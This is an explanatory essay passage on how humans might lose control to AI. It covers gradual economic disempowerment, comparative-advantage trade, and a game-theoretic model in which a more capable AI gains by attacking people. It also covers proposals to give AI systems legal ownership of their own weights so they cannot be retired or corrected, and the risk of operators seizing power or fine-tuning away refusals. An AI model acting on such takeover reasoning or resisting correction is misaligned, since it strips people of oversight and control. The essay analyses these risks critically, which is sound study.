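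People could lose control to a more capable agent without anyone planning it. Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI system choose suppliers, then set prices, then decide which staff to keep, because each change saves money. His competitors do the same. After ten years, nobody in the firm understands its finances well enough to overrule the system, and a firm that tried would go bankrupt before it regained control.

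*Who's in Charge?* adds that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. It doesn't predict that such teams will win, but if they outcompeted people working without AI and their work reflected human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from those values while humans were still nominally doing it.

The change could also be abrupt in places. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms may gradually reduce their human share as AI improves, or some firms may use only people and others only machines. In the second case, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the firms that use only people. If a chair costs $100 to make with people, a drop in the cost of making it with machines from $101 to $99 can lead all the buyers to switch.

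*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the political effect of relying on AI for tax income with that of relying on oil. A state that earns its income from oil instead of its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them, and a state that taxed AI instead of workers might behave similarly. The comparison is looser than the paper suggests. Saudi Arabia, one of the paper's examples, spends heavily on its citizens while giving them little political power, and Norway has a great deal of oil but has remained a democracy. Citizens seem to lose one protection when the state's income doesn't depend on them, but those in countries with strong institutions have others.

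The Saudi case also shows that people can be comfortable without having influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but no longer have a meaningful say in civilisation's direction. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Voters who still control the police and the power stations can take back influence they have given up, and most accounts of the step-by-step route explain the loss of influence better than they explain why it would be permanent.

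Defenders could answer that people's values might change along with their influence. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point of the process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. AI-made culture could shape politics, politics could loosen the rules on AI, and wider use of AI could then change culture further. The paper says social media algorithms have already had this effect by radicalising politics and eroding trust. Narayanan and Kapoor describe research on social media's harms as inconclusive and contested, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

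*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may not hold, because the supply of advanced chips and electricity depends on many of the institutions that decay in these scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

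The step-by-step route doesn't save the original argument, because it requires neither a single superior agent nor misaligned goals. But it matters to the "no remedy" premise, because it could remove the remedy before a misaligned agent appears. Such an agent would be much harder to stop if people had forgotten how to run their hospitals and banks without AI.

### Would trade make conflict unattractive?

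Some people expect AI systems to leave humans in peace because trade would be more profitable. This argument relies on *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI-run workshop can produce 20 designs or 10 chairs in a day, and a carpenter can produce 1 design or 4 chairs. To make a chair, the AI has to give up two designs, while the carpenter gives up only a quarter of one. If they trade at one design per chair, the carpenter can make four chairs and exchange them for four designs, where she could have drawn only one herself. The AI gets four chairs for four designs, instead of giving up eight to make them itself, so it is better off trading with her.

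This shows that people would still have something to sell, but not that they could live on what they earned. Suppose anyone can run another such workshop for $2 a day. Competition will push the price of a chair, excluding timber, down to about 20 cents and the price of a design to 10 cents. The carpenter's comparative advantage hasn't changed, so she should still make chairs, but she will earn only 80 cents a day.

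Cheap AI would make many other things cheap, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into work that machines don't yet do, as they have before. But food needs land and energy, and the owners of AI systems would bid for both. People who owned land or shares in AI companies might become rich, while people who had only their labour could be in serious trouble. One pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) ends with displaced workers unable to afford basic necessities.

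The argument from comparative advantage also depends on secure property rights. The AI buys chairs from the carpenter because it can't take her workshop. If it could, it would compare the gains from trading with her to the gains from using her timber, land and electricity itself.

Game theory makes this comparison explicit. Suppose people and an AI system each choose whether to cooperate or attack. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 4. If both attack, each gets 1. A side that attacks while the other is cooperating gets 3, and its victim gets 0. Here peace is the best outcome for everyone, but each side also has to worry about being the victim. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability $p$, it should cooperate only when

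$$4p > 3p + (1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes relations between humans and AI as what economists call an assurance game. It lists three conditions for cooperation and finds that current AI development meets none of them. AI systems' goals are opaque even to their developers, and the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no means of dealing with people who break an agreement.

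Now suppose the AI becomes more capable, so that a surprise attack on people who trust it is worth 5 to it instead of 3. It then does better by attacking no matter what people do, and people who foresee this will attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds more generally that once confrontation is worth at least as much to the AI as cooperation, the only equilibrium is conflict. Trade can therefore preserve peace only if it remains more valuable to the AI than conquest as the AI's abilities grow.

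The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed keeping trade attractive by giving AI systems basic economic rights under the law, such as the right to own property and make contracts. The systems could then profit from a long series of small exchanges with people, and would lose that income in a conflict. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes a contract that would give each AI system legal ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist, which nobody could take away. It adds that AI systems would want such a contract partly for protection against one another.

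Rights of this kind would address the AI's fear of being attacked, which is part of the problem in an assurance game, but they would also remove two protections that people now have. Systems that own property can accumulate it, so the second route to losing control would become easier. And if an AI system has a permanent right to its weights and computing power, its developer can no longer legally retire it or correct a bad goal. People would give up that remedy to weaken the system's motive to fight, before they could tell whether its goals were good.

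Powerful AI systems also might not extend to people the protections those systems wanted from one another. States have often kept treaties with their equals while taking land from peoples who couldn't resist.

### Control in the hands of a few people

If developers solved the problem of misaligned goals, a very capable AI would do what its operators wanted. The operators would then have the control that, according to the argument, the AI would have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a dilemma, because a misaligned system might take over and an aligned one might let its operators take over. They credit the second risk to the philosopher Simon Friederich, who wrote in 2023 that people with a near-monopoly on such AI may have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today".

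Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and tax collectors, and have sometimes fallen because those people stopped obeying. A ruler with obedient AI systems would need fewer such people. An owner who wanted to do harm would also do better with a reliable system than with a misaligned one, which might not carry out a long plan as intended.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the two dangers are strictly opposed. It matters whose goals a system shares. If its goals reflected the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be nobody it could be used against. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power and still refuse to help anyone else seize it. But a partly aligned system could also be both capable of a takeover and useful to a would-be dictator.

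They think many current methods do increase the risk of misuse in practice. The techniques that make a model helpful and honest also make it more useful to someone with bad intentions. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but whoever controls the model can undo this with a small amount of further training.

One response is to spread control widely. Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid concentrating power and say this often means making powerful AI more available, though they acknowledge that this could also release a dangerous superintelligence if one is possible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider publishing a model's weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because anyone can then remove the model's safety training. They put more hope in good governance, which would have to restrain both the most capable systems and the people who own them.
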